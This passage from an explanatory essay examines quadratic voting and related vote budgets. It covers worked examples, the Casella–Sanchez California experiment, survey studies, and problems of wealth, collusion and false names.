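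The theorem is less impressive when one option has a known advantage. A large town that knows the distribution of gains, and that it favours the library, could build the library without a vote. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, cite Ledyard and Palfrey's related result that an ordinary vote with the right threshold is enough in a very large electorate if the planner knows the distribution.

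Quadratic voting is more useful when officials don't know who cares more. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, examines such cases. Supporters of the expected loser take their own preference as a sign that the race may be closer than it looks, so they buy too many votes. The resulting welfare loss never exceeded 5% in his examples, and quadratic voting nearly always did better than giving each person one vote. Weyl notes that he used approximations rather than full proofs.

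### Equal credits instead of money

Instead of using money, officials can give every voter the same number of credits to spread over several issues. In *Voting Squared* (2015), Eric Posner and Weyl argued for using quadratic voting in politics, claiming that it should make politics fairer and more responsive to strength of preference.

Suppose a voter has C credits, cares about K issues with strengths s₁ to s_K, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on each. She does best by casting

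$$v_k = \sqrt{C}\,\frac{s_k}{\sqrt{s_1^2+\dots+s_K^2}}$$

votes on issue k. Her votes are again proportional to her strengths, but the formula divides each strength by a measure of how much she cares about everything on the ballot.

This works very well for the pub whose customers got golf, an entrance fee and a smoky room. Each customer cares three times as much about her main issue as about either of the others, so she casts three times as many votes on it. On every issue, the third of the customers who care most about it outvote the other two-thirds by 3 to 2, so everyone gets what she wants most.

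It works less well if some people have more at stake on everything. Suppose the town votes on the library and three other issues, everyone has 100 credits, and each of the sixty cares equally about all four. They cast 5 votes each for the pool, or 300 in total. Each of the forty always cares about the library with a strength of 3, but their votes depend on what else they care about:

| Strengths of each of the forty (library first) | Votes each casts for the library | Total for the library | Winner |
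|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8.7 | 346 | Library |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.0 | 200 | Pool |
| 3, 6, 6, 6 | 2.8 | 111 | Pool |

In the second row, the forty care three times as much as the sixty about every issue, but they have the same influence as if they cared no more than the sixty. In the third row, they have less say over the library than the sixty do because their other problems are worse. A tenant whose housing, health and schooling are all on the ballot can say which matters most to her, but not that all three matter more to her than a bus shelter matters to her neighbour.

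Casella and Sanchez explain that the side with the larger total gain wins under equal credits if people's preferences are similar in overall strength, which is more likely when the ballot covers many unrelated issues. Otherwise, people have to accept the budget itself as the right way to compare strength between persons, a convention much like giving everyone a range from 0 to 1.

Whoever writes the ballot can also manipulate quadratic voting in a similar way. Suppose the ballot in the first row also includes a proposal to close the school that the forty's children attend. The forty care about this with a strength of 9, and the sixty don't care at all. The forty save the school easily, but they now have only 3.1 votes each for the library, and the pool wins by 300 to 124. Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* mentions the danger that quadratic voting could make control of the agenda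 more important.

Equal credits also limit a small group's influence. A person who cares about only one of K issues casts √K times as many votes on it as a person who cares equally about all of them. With ten issues, a minority that cares only about one needs about 24% of the voters to beat a majority that cares equally about all ten. Ten worshippers facing ninety opponents would need more than 81 issues on the ballot, and even that wouldn't be enough if the ninety cared especially about banning the services.

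### Storable votes and linked decisions

The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes are a simpler budget. Voters can save votes from one decision and cast them on another, and each vote uses the same amount of the budget. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested this in a laboratory, and participants cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. Their strategies differed from the theoretically recommended ones, but the groups still came very close to the predicted efficiency.

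If each extra vote on an issue uses no more of the budget than the last, a voter in a large electorate does best by putting all her spare votes on one issue. Casella and Gelman therefore simplified the scheme to one ordinary vote on each issue plus a single bonus vote. In the pub, if the bonus vote is worth the same as an ordinary one, every question ties, because each member of the minority casts 2 votes and each of their opponents, who are twice as numerous, casts 1. If the bonus vote is worth slightly more, the minority wins.

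Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed linking decisions instead. Suppose officials know that about 20 of 100 similar decisions matter a great deal to a typical resident. They ask each resident to mark exactly 20 as important, so marking a trivial one means leaving out one she cares about. Casella and Sanchez summarise the theorem as showing that people can be induced to answer truthfully without any loss of utility as the number of similar decisions becomes very large. But officials have to know in advance how preferences are distributed, and a resident with 50 serious concerns gets only 20 marks.

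We can compare the budgets in the earlier case where strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but with four unrelated issues instead of one.

| Rule | Share of the possible gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 87% |
| One bonus vote | 92% |
| Equal credits at a quadratic price | 97% |
| Quadratic voting in money, if money is worth the same to everyone | close to 100% |

Even the single bonus vote recovers more than a third of what majority rule loses. But the calculation assumes that people use their votes well and that nobody is systematically more affected than anybody else.

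### A test on California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both budgets on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four proposals being prepared for the state ballot: bilingual teaching, checks on immigration status, a longer wait for teachers' tenure, and public votes on large bond issues. Each person said how she would vote on each proposal and divided 100 points among the four by how important each was to her.

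About half the participants then received a bonus vote. The others used a simplified quadratic scheme in which they could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation that supported any proposal that passed.

Neither budget changed the result on any proposal. Each half of the sample voted on the same four proposals, and the smaller side had more points in only one of these eight contests. That was the immigration proposal in the bonus-vote group, where the smaller side had 125 people and the larger had 129. Eight contests are not many, and the researchers had chosen proposals that were unlikely to produce a landslide. Still, there is no sign in these data that small groups usually care enough to outweigh large ones.

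To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 artificial ones from each half of the sample. They averaged the results over several assumptions about how people use their votes:

| | Bonus vote | Simplified quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
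| Share of the possible gain under the budget | 85% | 98% |
| Electorates with a minority victory in which total points fell | 11% | 31% |

When they combined the two halves, majority rule captured 89% of the possible gain, the bonus vote 94% and quadratic voting 97%. These figures are close to those in the theoretical comparison, but the differences in the simulations weren't statistically significant. When the simulated voters made the choices that real participants had made, total points fell in 28% of the electorates with a minority victory under the bonus vote and in 36% under quadratic voting.

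One reason is that people chose heavy votes too often. Forty per cent chose the single heaviest vote, although their own points implied that only 24% should have. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting did better in their data when everyone also had to cast an ordinary vote on each proposal, which limited the influence of the heavy votes.

The budgets also spread success more evenly when the researchers weighted each person's wins by the points she had given them. But everyone's points added up to 100, so the test couldn't show whether a budget helps people who care more about everything.

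### Credits as a survey question

Most of the other experiments use credits to measure opinions, with no decision at stake. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked registered US voters about ten policies. About a thousand people answered on a seven-point rating scale, another thousand spread 100 credits over the policies, and a third group of the same size did both.

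The credits made people choose which policies to take a strong position on. Among people who used both methods, 13.1% took a strong position on eight or more policies with the scale, compared with 7.2% with credits. People using credits revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the scale.

Quarfoot and colleagues also asked participants which issues they would like information about in order to take action. On both instruments, people who strongly favoured a policy asked for it about 42% or 43% of the time. Among the quadratic voters in this group, those who had cast four or more votes asked more often than those who had cast three. Ticking a box takes little effort, so these requests are weak evidence of what people would do.

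Donations are a better test of strength of preference. *I can show what I really like* (Cheng et al., 2021) compared rating scales and credits with how much of a $35 prize people said they would give away. One experiment was about charities and the other about features of watching videos online. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), answers given in credits matched the donations significantly better than ratings did, and medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

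In the most careful comparison, *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten surveyed 3,551 Americans in 2018. They randomly assigned people to use a rating scale, the same scale followed by a question about how important each issue was to them, or a budget of 100 credits for voting on the issues. Participants could then promise to donate part of a $100 prize, if they won it, to groups on either side of the gun and immigration debates. Four months later, some had a chance to write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

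When opinions were measured with credits rather than the rating scale, the predicted difference in donations between the strongest opponents and strongest supporters of gun control was 0.59 standard deviations larger, or about $20. The corresponding increase was 0.37 for donations about immigration, 0.68 for the length of letters about abortion, and only 0.03 for the length of letters about the minimum wage. Adding the importance question to the rating scale reduced the advantage of credits. Credits still predicted donations about guns clearly better than this longer questionnaire did, but not donations about immigration.

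The size of these advantages is hard to interpret. Few participants cast as many as seven votes on one issue, so "the strongest support" is a rarer position with credits than on a rating scale. That alone will make the difference between the two ends of the range look larger. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in their estimates grew along with the signal. They also ask whether two people who each cast three votes care equally, but they can't tell from their experiment.

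It is also unclear whether any benefit comes from the quadratic price. A fixed budget with a flat price would force people to compare issues too, and Cavaillé and colleagues suggest testing the two pricing rules against each other.

The complexity of voting with credits had modest drawbacks in these surveys. Quarfoot and colleagues found similar completion rates, 65% with credits and 68% with ratings, though people enjoyed using credits slightly less. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, 6% of those with credits dropped out, compared with 1% of the others. Fewer participants than expected left an issue without votes, so some may have spent leftover credits on issues they didn't care about.

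### Legislators, city budgets and chatbot answers

Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills to fund first. A commenter on Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) remarked that the winning bill already polled extremely well. An ordinary vote would probably also pick a bill that nearly everyone likes, so this case is weak evidence of how quadratic voting works when a few members care intensely about something the rest don't want.

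New Yorkers have used credits to rank local spending proposals in a pilot organised by the RadicalxChange Foundation. *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, the foundation's report on its own pilot, concludes that the method can be secure and practical for polls and local decisions. That conclusion is about whether people can use the method, not whether the ranking reflected how much they cared.

An AI developer could give credits to annotators as well. In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, an annotator with 100 credits for the three prompts would put almost 10 votes on correcting the dangerous error and about 0.02 on each style improvement, so the safer model would win easily. But if she got a fresh 100 credits for a batch of three trivial style comparisons, she would have 5.8 votes for each. A developer would need large, randomly mixed batches to stop trivial comparisons from gaining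 weight this way.

Annotators have little reason to exaggerate anyway, but the price might still help by making them compare a misplaced comma with a wrong dose.

### When rich and poor want different things

When people buy votes with money, a rich person can buy more than a poor person whose preference is equally strong. Suppose each of sixty poor residents would gain 3 units of well-being from a clinic, and each of forty rich residents would gain 1 unit from a marina. A dollar is worth ten times as much to a poor resident as to a rich one. If each rich resident buys one vote, each poor resident buys 0.3, and the marina wins by 40 votes to 18. The clinic would have produced a total gain of 180 units, compared with 40 from the marina, and majority rule would have chosen it.

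If wealth is unrelated to which side people take, these distortions tend to cancel out, and quadratic voting in money can still do better than majority rule. It does worst when the rich and the poor disagree, which is also when people are most likely to worry about it.

Rebates don't solve this. Everyone gets roughly the same amount back, which helps the poor afterwards, but the marina still wins. A defender could say that public decisions should follow willingness to pay and that taxes should deal with inequality, but that is convincing only if the taxes are in place.

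Another objection to selling votes applies no matter who wins. If a decision binds people partly because everyone had an equal opportunity to influence it, selling votes undermines the decision's authority even when it raises average utility. This objection is close to Rawls's concern with equal standing.

Equal credits answer most of this objection, because nobody can buy more influence than anyone else, and a voter who has little say on one issue has chosen to save her credits for another. Someone who thinks each separate decision needs an equal vote will still object. The town also loses the one advantage of using money, which let a person show, however badly, that she had more at stake than others on every issue.

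### Friends, false names and vote trading

A voter can avoid the rising price by having friends buy some of the votes. Ten votes cost one person $100, but ten people can buy one vote each for $10 in total.

Suppose winning is worth $200 to everyone in the town, so each person buys one vote and the pool leads by 60 to 40. Six library supporters agree to act in their common interest. Each vote is worth $2 to each of them, or $12 to the group, so each buys six votes. The library now wins with 70 votes, although its supporters care no more than anyone else. Under majority rule, these six people would still have had only six votes. Overcoming Bias also makes this comparison and describes collusion as the main worry about quadratic voting.

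Weyl replies that such agreements are fragile. Each of the six members pays $36 instead of $1, and her sixth vote costs about $12 but is worth only $2 to her. With a secret ballot, she could break her promise without anyone knowing. He argues that members always have a reason to cheat in a very large and evenly balanced electorate.

The reply to concerns about collusion is weaker when one side has a clear advantage. Weyl used California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage as a test case and estimated that three to seven of the most extreme voters could do serious damage if nobody expected them to collude. He thought the conspirators' temptation to cheat on their agreement would raise the number needed to nearly 100, and that the authorities might notice a conspiracy that large. Other voters could also respond by buying more votes. These figures all depend on approximations and on assumptions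 about how many people hold extreme views.

False names have a similar effect. A library supporter who would normally buy three votes could register under ten names and buy thirty for $90, instead of the $900 they would cost under one name. Ordinary voting is vulnerable too, but ten names would give her only ten votes. A town with a reliable electoral roll can control this much more easily than an anonymous online poll.

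People can still trade votes when they have a budget of credits. Another reader of Marginal Revolution asked what would stop someone from selling single votes to a hundred other people. Suppose ten legislators have 100 credits each and each has a favourite bill. If they spend all their credits on their own bills, each bill gets 10 votes. If they agree to spread their credits evenly over all ten bills, each bill gets about 32. Legislators who know and trust each other could therefore get about three times as many votes for each bill, and the total would look like strong support.

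### When voters misjudge their chance of mattering

Votes are proportional to strength of preference only if people agree about how likely a vote is to matter. If the forty in the original example thought a vote was a third as likely to matter as the sixty did, each would buy one vote instead of three, and the pool would win by 60 to 40. With credits, people may also move votes away from an issue they consider hopeless, so the count understates how much they care about it.

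In a large electorate, voters gain almost nothing by calculating the correct number of votes to buy. Suppose a million people vote on an evenly balanced question, and winning is worth $1,000 to each of them. By the logic of Lalley and Weyl's model, each should buy about 0.45 votes, for about 20 cents. People seem unlikely to arrive at that number by correctly estimating their influence. Kaplow and Kominers (2016) argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that social and psychological forces would determine how many votes people cast, as they already determine who turns out.

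Weyl finds that it can help when voters overestimate their influence or simply want to express a view, because ordinary people then buy more votes than is strictly rational, which makes it harder for a lone extremist to buy the result. When the two sides are evenly balanced, some loss remains even in very large electorates, but he estimates that it is usually smaller than when each person has one vote.

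This reply assumes that the errors are unrelated to which side people are on. If campaigners persuade one side that every vote is vital, or if people with little money or education are more likely to think that voting is useless, the errors won't cancel out. The tenants in damp flats, who no longer expect repairs, might save their credits for something they think they can win.
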